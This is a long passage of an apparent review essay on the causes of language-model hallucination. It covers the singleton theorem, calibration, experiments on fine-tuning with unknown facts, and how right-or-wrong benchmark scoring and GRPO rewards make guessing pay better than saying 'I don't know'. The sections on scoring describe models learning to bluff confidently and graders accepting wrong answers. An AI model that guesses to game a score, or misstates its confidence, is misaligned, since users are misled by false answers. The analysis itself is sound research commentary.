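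In general, the size of this slope equals $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, training has missed an easy rescaling that would lower the loss. This argument assumes that the network can learn the adjustment, as does Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about calibration over meanings.

Anyone who can compute the model's probabilities can estimate $\delta$ by comparing the fractions of training texts and generated texts whose probabilities exceed the threshold.

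### One stranger and three models

For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid items, so the misclassification rate is one half. Neither the model's output nor the real text is ever above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

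Suppose the training texts about such strangers give the date nine times out of ten and otherwise say "I don't know". The table compares three models that have no information about the right date.

| What the model writes | Misclassification rate | $\delta$ | Lower limit from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" 10% of the time, otherwise a random date | 0.45 | 0 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
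| "I don't know" 10% of the time, otherwise 3 July | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0% | 89.8% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

The model in the top row is calibrated, and it abstains exactly as often as the people who wrote its training text. But those people usually knew the date, which the model hasn't learned. Adding more abstentions to the text would make the model abstain more often, but at the writers' rate rather than when it lacks the information. If half of the texts about each person contained "I don't know" instead of a birthday, a calibrated model would abstain half of the time, even about people whose birthdays it had memorised.

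The other two models are equally miscalibrated, but only one of them avoids errors. A model here must be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense to avoid errors, but miscalibration does not guarantee fewer errors.

The falsehoods in the top row also depend on sampling. "I don't know" has a probability of 10%, while each date has only about 0.25%, so a program that always chose the most likely reply would abstain about every stranger. It would do so only if abstentions made up more than 1 in 366 of the training texts and all used the same wording. In practice, programs choose replies one token at a time, and such abstentions are rare in pretraining text.

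### Counting the facts that appear once

A model that has seen Einstein's birthday many times rarely gets it wrong. To predict an overall error rate, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often a question concerns a fact missing from the training data. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

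Suppose a local newspaper has printed ten articles about people: four about the mayor, three about a footballer and one each about three others. If you remove one article at random, there is a 30% chance that none of the remaining nine is about the same person. The Good–Turing estimate therefore puts the chance that the next article is about someone new at 30%, the share of articles whose subject appears exactly once.

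Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, $sr$, in the same way. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. An "I don't know" in the data does not count as an answer. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta ,$$

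where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms matter for small collections. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. With one million examples it is only about 7.7%.

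The errors don't have to be about the singletons themselves. A model could memorise every fact it saw once and the limit would still hold, because singletons are only used to estimate how many facts the model never saw.

The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that training cannot depend on a birthday that is missing from the data. The calculation therefore comes out the same if that birthday is drawn after training, when the classifier's answer for each of the 365 dates is already fixed. If the classifier rejects a date, it is wrong in the one case in 365 where that date is right. If it accepts the date, it is wrong in the other 364 cases, but each wrong date has only 1/364 of the right date's weight in the test. Either way, the date adds 1/730 to the expected misclassification rate, so the 365 dates add up to one half, whatever the architecture or training method.

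Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million facts, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so calibration alone does not force a model to make more errors than this.

Kalai and Vempala presented the original version of the theorem at the STOC conference in 2024, without questions or abstentions. Their model produced documents with at most one fact each, and they called facts that appear only once in the training data "monofacts". If half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of its own posts of this kind. The later theorem adds prompts and "I don't know", and it needs calibration at only one threshold,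 whereas the earlier one subtracted miscalibration across all probability levels.

The 20% figure depends on two assumptions, which limit what it means for users. The first is that the facts follow no pattern, but real facts usually have some. Someone called Noelle is more likely than most people to have a birthday in December, so a model that has learned this will guess slightly better than chance. The second is that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where this assumption fails. That is reasonable for unusual questions, but people who mostly ask about celebrities and capital cities would see fewer errors.

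### A test with films and invented biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and measured how often models then produced falsehoods. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then produced 10,000 of its own. They controlled how often the facts repeated by drawing the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts are very common and many are rare.

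As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem's formula has a slope of 1 with respect to the monofact rate, but it also subtracts miscalibration, which rose too. Miao and Kearns found that the numbers varied a good deal between kinds of model and data, so they use the formula as a guide to the direction of the effects. Their result supports the claim that more once-only facts lead to more falsehoods, but it is weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

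They also fine-tuned four small transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer falsehoods. Because the models were already pretrained, the experiment tests the next-token loss on new facts but does not reproduce pretraining.

Miao and Kearns then introduced miscalibration on purpose to test its effect. In one run with T5-Small and a monofact rate of about 28%, they trained normally for two thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the rate of falsehoods fell by about 40%. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same late repetition made falsehoods more common. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced falsehoods by 8–10%, and combining early and late repetition had no benefit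 in any of the models.

Miao and Kearns explain the reduction by a shift of probability towards facts that the model has learned well. They measured falsehoods in text that the model produced without a prompt, where it can stay with familiar biographies. It can't do this when a user asks about a particular person. On direct questions about the people in the biographies, the model's error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, while ordinary training slowly kept lowering it. The technique may therefore do little to improve answers to such questions.

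The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and affiliations that match those of Kalai and Vempala. Another experiment of this kind would be less informative than tests by researchers less involved in the theory, using models that learn their facts in pretraining.

### Whether calibration is really to blame

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that hallucination comes mainly from innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. This is a simpler property than calibration, which the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests is the cause. A calibrated model must have innovation whenever a substantial share of true statements is missing from the data. But an uncalibrated model can have it too, as the model that always guesses 3 July does.

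The argument uses the original theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Suppose a model gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements, and only one in a thousand of those is true. Since nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones, almost 30% of the model's output will be false on average, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that only repeats true statements from its training data never hallucinates in this framework.

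Under their weaker assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on hallucination shrinks as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would remove hallucination entirely. Das and Srivastava address this with limits that depend on the innovation rate rather than the size of the training set. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but not if the model keeps the same share of its probability on unseen statements.

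This argument applies only to facts that follow no rule, such as someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch. Kalai and Vempala set aside facts that do follow a rule, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule and then state new truths reliably.

### Falsehoods about facts that the data repeat

Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but they fit the singleton theorem poorly. Most publications appear many times in the training data, on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in other reference lists, so by Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, the singleton rate for publications should be low.

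The theorem sets only a lower limit on errors, so invented references don't contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. In their framework, this is a source of misclassification separate from missing information. But they did not test this explanation for references, and with two explanations available, almost any high error rate can fit the theory. An error rate well below the singleton rate would be much harder to explain, if the base model were calibrated and answered questions about arbitrary facts.

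The clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, an old design that chooses each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on. In a modern example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted one by spelling the word out.

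Hu, Tong and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether models go wrong even when they have the relevant facts (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026). They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on 2,925 such questions, with web search switched off. When the options were names alone, these combinations chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked directly about the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues think a familiar association with one name outweighs the fact that should settle the question.

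*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also reports that in 16–47% of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the model had given the correct concept a substantial probability. This share grew with model size. A calibrated model would also make some of these errors, because if it gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, it will sample a different answer 60% of the time. But the paper attributes the effect to instruction tuning, which concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers.

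Both studies concern models after post-training, so the theorem about base models does not apply to them. But they show that missing facts cannot account for all the errors users see. Kalai and colleagues list other causes, including false statements in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking certain codes.

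### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they call hallucination mathematically inevitable for every language model, whatever its size or training. One of their proofs adapts Cantor's diagonal argument. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once.

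This proof defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and it doesn't show how often errors occur or whether anyone would ask those questions. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof assigns question $k$ to model $k \bmod (k+1)$, but this number is always $k$, so the construction again yields only one failure per model. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would fix the proof.

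Another of their proofs uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any model must get infinitely many of these questions wrong. However, their theorem allows only "yes" and "no" as answers. A program could run the code for a million steps, answer "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know", without ever being wrong. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal but regard it as a sign that the model is incomplete, so much of the disagreement depends on whether abstaining counts as failure. The same reply applies to their point that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This limits how many questions the model can answer correctly, but it doesn't force the model to answer the others.

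Research on "language generation in the limit" reaches a more hopeful result under different assumptions. An algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones, without feedback on its errors. As Das and Srivastava recount, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that this is possible even where identifying the language is not. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) states that an algorithm can do it with only finitely many errors for any countable collection of languages. Unlike a model in pretraining, the algorithm doesn't have to match how often each string occurs in real text. The result also holds only eventually, given an unlimited supply of examples, so it doesn't guarantee low error rates for a model trained on a fixed dataset.

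Kalai and Vempala wrote in their first paper that their theorem does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues later argued that errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

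By the same reasoning, Kalai and colleagues say that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its replies should not follow the frequencies of the training text. Even if people wrote a date nine times out of ten in that text, an assistant with no information about the date should say "I don't know". It could still be well calibrated in the everyday sense by telling a user who insists on a guess that the guess has a one in 365 chance of being right.

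## Why right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best policy

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. Whether the model keeps doing this depends on how the admission is scored. Automatic checks commonly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as do most of the best-known tests. A made-up date then never scores lower than "I don't know", and occasionally it gets a point.

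### Why abstaining never wins

Under this scoring, a guess never scores lower than abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess has a higher expected score. An answer's expected score is the probability that it is right. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 and can't all be zero. The most likely answer therefore has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero.

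The proof holds whatever the model believes. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will, on average, score about 2.7 points and make 997 false statements, while one that always abstains will make no false statements but score zero. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because the scoring still favours a guess when the search is inconclusive.

Other careful replies score no better than "I don't know". If a test requires an exact date, "sometime in autumn" scores 0 even when it is true, and so does a request for more context. The exception is a question whose correct option is "cannot be determined", which is scored like any other right answer.

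Unreliable grading makes bluffing even more attractive. Many tests use a language model to check answers against the solution, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, even an answer with no chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

### A penalty for errors sets a threshold

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

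$$p - (1-p)L ,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t = L/(1+L)$. Below that threshold, abstaining is the better choice.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score at $p = 0.60$ | At $p = 0.80$ | At $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so the model needs to be right more than three times out of four. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

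Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper examined the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Under Chow's rule, a system picks the most likely category if its probability is high enough and otherwise rejects the input. The threshold depends on how heavily rejections are penalised relative to errors.

Some exams also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and, in earlier years, the American SAT. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.2. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should guess.

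An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining: 1 for a right answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ turns these into 1, 0 and $-L$, where $L = t/(1-t)$, so both versions favour the same choices. Kalai and colleagues prefer partial credit because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the points, answering raises your expected score only when you are more than 75% likely to be right.

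No penalty can give a model the probability $p$ that its answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were right 80% of the time will answer when the penalty is 3, losing an average of 0.6 points per question. A fixed threshold also makes the decision to answer depend only on whether $p$ is above or below it, so a model gains nothing by distinguishing 0.80 from 0.95 when the threshold is 0.75.

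Varying the threshold removes this limitation. Imagine that the model states a confidence $c$, and that its answer counts only if $c$ is above a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. Otherwise the reply counts as an abstention. With partial credit for abstaining, the expected score is

$$\int_0^c p\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = pc + \frac{1-c^2}{2} .$$

The expected score has slope $p - c$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the true probability of being correct, so the best confidence to state is $p$. Any other value lowers the expected score by $(p-c)^2/2$, half the squared error that makes the Brier score proper.

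### From the reward to the weights

A reward affects a model only through the updates that training computes from it. Some common algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), take a group of attempts at the same question and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. In its usual form, GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

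Take ten replies to one question, of which two are right, five are wrong and three say "I don't know".

| Reply | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | After normalising | Reward with a penalty of 1 | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +2.00 | 1 | +1.66 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Average of the seven answers | | | +0.21 | | −0.16 |

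With the right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The seven attempts that gave an answer gain 0.21 on average, while each abstention loses 0.50. With the penalty, abstaining gains and answering loses on average.

A toy model that chooses only between these three kinds of reply illustrates the effect. It starts with a 20% chance of answering correctly, a 50% chance of answering wrongly and a 30% chance of abstaining. One update with a step size of 1 and the right-or-wrong reward changes these probabilities to 32%, 41% and 27%. With the penalty instead, they become 30%, 34% and 36%.

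The right-or-wrong reward can encourage guessing even though wrong answers lose probability in both cases. Training can make the right answer to this particular question more likely, but that doesn't help with a new question about an unrelated fact. All seven attempts gave an answer, however, and that tendency could carry over to the new question. Only experiments can show how far a real network generalises in this way.

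The break-even point agrees with the threshold formula. Two of the seven answers were right, a share of 0.286, which is exactly the threshold the formula gives for a penalty of 0.4. With any larger penalty, the update favours abstaining on this question.

If none of the ten replies is right, the right-or-wrong reward gives every reply 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same group does provide a training signal. If seven replies are wrong and three are abstentions, each wrong answer gets −0.65 and each abstention gets +1.53. The penalty therefore provides the clearest signal on questions that are beyond the model, where the right-or-wrong reward has no effect.

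The pressure to guess therefore depends on how often guesses succeed. Ten random guesses at a birthday include the right date only 2.7% of the time, so most such questions produce no update. For a question with four options, the figure is 94%. When successes are rare, the algorithm also gives each one more weight. If a model abstains nine times and guesses correctly once, the guess gets a weight of +3 and each abstention gets −0.33.

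A penalty for wrong answers makes a difference only in groups where the model abstains in some replies. If all ten replies give an answer, two right and eight wrong, normalising turns rewards of 1 and −1 into exactly the same numbers as rewards of 1 and 0.

Simpler algorithms don't compare answers within the group. The lecture notes *CS336 Lecture 17* describe the basic policy gradient as imitation training weighted by reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model is trained to imitate whichever of its own answers happened to be right. "I don't know" then loses probability only because right answers gain it.

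### Schulman's case for rewards over imitation

In a public lecture series at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to make things up and that reinforcement learning could correct this. The university released the talk on its podcast, Berkeley Talks, as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

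According to an account of the talk in The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and imitation training as teaching it how to use them. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "sci-fi", a model that already has this fact learns to answer from its stored facts. If another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo", a model without that fact learns to produce a title anyway. The answer is correct, but the model has been trained to state something it had no basis for. Examples can also cause the opposite error by teaching a model to withhold facts it has.

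The people who write the examples don't know what the model knows. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that imitation in general makes a model overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less. If the writers can answer 90% of the questions and the model can answer only 60%, a model that abstains as often as they do will answer at least 30% of the questions without knowing the answer.

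The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explains Schulman's reasoning at greater length in an essay. He limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes summarising a supplied text, where the writer and the model have the same information. He also applies the argument to the then-common practice of training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The small model's knowledge differs from ChatGPT's, so this training would teach it to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and to abstain on some questions that it could have answered itself.

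In Schulman's two-step remedy, imitation can first teach a model phrases for expressing doubt, questioning a premise or admitting a mistake. Reinforcement learning can then teach it when to use them, because the model gets feedback on each answer it tries. This relies on the model having some internal indication of whether it knows the answer, which Schulman thought it had, at least for simple questions.

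Goldberg writes that reinforcement learning doesn't encourage a model to lie, because made-up answers will score badly in the long run, but that depends on the scoring. When errors and abstentions both earn 0, training can improve the model's use of what it knows, but it doesn't favour abstaining over guessing when the model knows nothing. Goldberg's suggested scoring avoids this problem by giving a correct answer a very high score, an abstention a medium-low score and an error a strongly negative one. He warns that this balance is hard to get right. He would first have the model imitate some "I don't know" answers, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never produces.

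*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How* (2024) similarly proposes that a model falls back on a default kind of reply when a question is unfamiliar, and that rewarding uncertain replies more than wrong ones makes uncertainty the default.

Schulman did not think the feedback OpenAI used was good enough for this. Its reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much more correct or informative the better one was. Labellers often lacked the information to check a claim, so they approved of what sounded convincing. A long answer might contain one error among a hundred correct lines of code, and a judgement on the whole answer does little to identify it.

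### What developers train on and what they select for

In a talk about the research by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. The *Nature* article mostly argues instead that developers choose between models, data and algorithms using test scores that treat abstaining as failure. OpenAI similarly warns that if the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses, "models will keep learning to guess".

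The way developers choose between models can favour guessing even if no training reward does. Two candidate models might each answer 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the second, which scores 64% against 60%, although it makes 360 errors and the first makes none. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the first would win by 600 points to 280.

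Vempala's statement is too strong as a claim about all post-training. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to value humility, and the K2 Team included abstention in one of its areas for reinforcement learning. For published methods that use a right-or-wrong reward, the statement follows from how the reward is defined, provided the model sometimes abstains during training. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what the reward is.

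To show that such rewards cause guessing, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the reward for "I don't know", and then compare how often the copies abstain on new questions they can't answer. They would also need to count abstentions before training, because training can't reduce abstention in a model that never abstained.

Evidence about selection would come from records of the candidates a developer considered and its reasons for choosing one. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests favour guessing and that a technique for reducing errors can lower accuracy. These findings give developers a motive to select models that guess, but they don't show that any developer has done so. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini is some evidence that accuracy isn't decisive, because the model's accuracy on SimpleQA was about two percentage points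 lower than o4-mini's, though it made far fewer errors.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the rewards are the main cause, a single developer can fix the problem by changing them. If selection is the main cause, a better reward may already exist but go unused because it lowers scores on the tests that customers and rivals look at. Both explanations can also apply at once, since a developer may adopt a right-or-wrong reward because it raises those scores.

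### Telling the model the rules

Kalai and colleagues propose changing what the tests favour by using "open rubrics", questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In their 2025 preprint, they suggest adding an instruction to answer only above a given level of confidence, along with the penalty for mistakes. If there were no penalty, the instruction would be to make a best guess, as if taking an exam.

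Examiners usually apply penalties for errors only when they add up the score, and the model is never told about them. To see why this matters, suppose the model's chances of answering four questions correctly are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30.

| Policy | Expected total, penalty 0 | Expected total, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all four | 2.65 | −1.40 |
| Answer only above 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Read the rubric and adjust | 2.65 | 1.00 |

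If the test doesn't specify the penalty, which of the first two policies scores higher depends on which of the two scoring rules is used, and developers will disagree about which rule is fair. A model that can adjust to a stated penalty does as well as possible under both. The examiner can then choose somewhat arbitrary, or even random, thresholds without treating any model unfairly.

Kalai and colleagues call the ability to do this at every threshold "behavioural calibration". An examiner can check it by comparing right answers and errors across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage or adding up the probabilities of all the ways of phrasing one answer.

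"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding these instructions to tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software. A separate test for hallucination would have little influence if a model lost points on all the others for being careful. By contrast, one extra test can stop a model from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score.

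A model that does well on a test with an open rubric has shown that it can hold back from guessing. Even if it follows such rubrics perfectly, it could still guess confidently when a question doesn't state a penalty.

### Objections to rewarding abstention

People who use chatbots may prefer an answer to "I don't know". Someone looking for ideas, or for a lead that takes ten seconds to check, loses little from a wrong reply and may get nothing from an abstention. In the formula, $L$ is small for such a person, so the right threshold for them is low. The objection is therefore an argument against setting a high threshold for everyone, but not against penalising errors.

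Users' apparent preferences can also differ from what serves them. They notice at once when a model declines to answer, but may never discover that an answer was wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 to a user and a wrong one −3, but the user notices only one error in four and takes the rest for right answers, the average error appears to be worth $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac34(1) = 0$, the same as an abstention. A developer who relied on this user's immediate ratings would in effect be using right-or-wrong scoring again.

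A model could instead keep answering and state its confidence, which helps users who pay attention to it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding the answer may be better for users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

Goldberg's worry about too much abstention is serious. A model that always says "I don't know" scores 0 under every penalty, which beats any model that loses more points on wrong answers than it earns on right ones. If a model is right on 70% of a set of questions but can't tell which ones, a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer gives it an average score of −0.2 per question for answering. Training would then push it to abstain on all of them, and users would lose every right answer.

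To avoid this, the model has to distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. If it could divide the same set into a half where it is right 95% of the time and a half where it is right 45% of the time, it could answer only the first half and earn 0.4 per question over the whole set. A penalty is therefore only as useful as the model's ability to recognise its own likely errors, and a high penalty makes a model without that ability useless as an assistant.

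How much harm an error does also depends on the situation. In Kalai and colleagues' examples, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. People could not agree on a penalty for every question. Stating the penalty in the prompt removes the need to agree, but the test then no longer measures whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric could measure this, if someone worked out suitable scores for each context.

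"Right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are also too coarse for long answers. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 36%. If one false claim counts as failure, a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.5 would write nothing. If the same threshold applied to each claim separately, the model could include all 20.

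Finally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A company that builds a product on a model can do this for its users by putting a confidence threshold in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. For everyone else, the developer has to choose a default. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking requires some penalty for wrong answers, but it is compatible with a threshold of either 1% or 99%.

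## Experiments on imitation and human preference feedback

In April 2023, John Schulman conjectured that imitation can teach a model to make things up. To test this, researchers have to find out which facts a model already has, train copies of it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts, and compare the copies' answers to new questions. Two groups published experiments of this kind in 2024. Preference feedback may cause overconfidence in a different way, because the people and reward models that judge answers may rate confident wording higher even when it is no more accurate.

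### Training on facts the model doesn't have

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, knew. They asked it short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they recorded 16 sampled answers and one "greedy" answer, made by always choosing the most likely token. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They called a fact "highly known" if the greedy answer was right under all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was right under only some of them, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were right.

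They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained a copy of the model on each. The test questions were about other facts, so each copy had to rely on knowledge from pretraining. A lower score meant the copy had become worse at using that knowledge.

The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on questions held back from training peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a copy had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes the copies had memorised all the examples, and those trained on more unknown facts were less accurate on the held-back questions. Removing the unknown facts before training prevented most of the decline.

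A simple formula summarises the results:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u ,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4 points. The measured accuracy in this case fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The effect also reached kinds of fact that were absent from the training set, though with smaller coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

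The most extreme copy was trained only on unknown facts. At its best stopping point, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions about highly known facts, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think that such a copy has learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, much as Schulman suggested. But the results would look similar if memorising arbitrary facts had instead damaged the weights that store the facts it had learned earlier.

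None of the training examples in these runs contained an abstention, so a copy could not learn to abstain. The experiment shows that wrong answers replaced right ones, but it can't show whether guesses replaced "I don't know". In a separate run, Gekhman and colleagues used the same questions, half of which the model did not know, and changed the answers to that half to "I don't know". The table shows their results converted to shares of all test questions.

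| Training answer for unknown facts | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Changing the labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about seven right answers per 100 questions. The cautious copy would therefore score lower on a test that only counts right answers, but higher on one that deducts more than a fifth of a point for each wrong answer.

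Training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for training only on facts that the model knows well. Nearly all of the difference came from test questions about other "maybe known" facts, where accuracy was 69.9% rather than 60.1%. A developer who removes every fact the model is unsure of may therefore remove the examples that teach it to use uncertain knowledge.

The experiment covers only one model, because sorting the questions took more than 15 million answers. Gekhman and colleagues point to several studies with similar results, including one by Ren and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions and much shorter training. Another, by Ghosal and colleagues, found that training on well-known facts produced more accurate models than training on obscure ones. Gekhman and colleagues add that the developers of Llama 3 matched their training examples to what the model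 had learned in pretraining.

Later work suggests a more specific mechanism. Sun and colleagues found, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that teaching a model a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might then put other places there too. This would produce false answers without any general habit of guessing. The paper also criticises earlier studies for relying mainly on questions answered from memory, and for mixing different kinds of knowledge in the same training set, which makes it hard to tell which kind causes the false answers.

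### What a model falls back on

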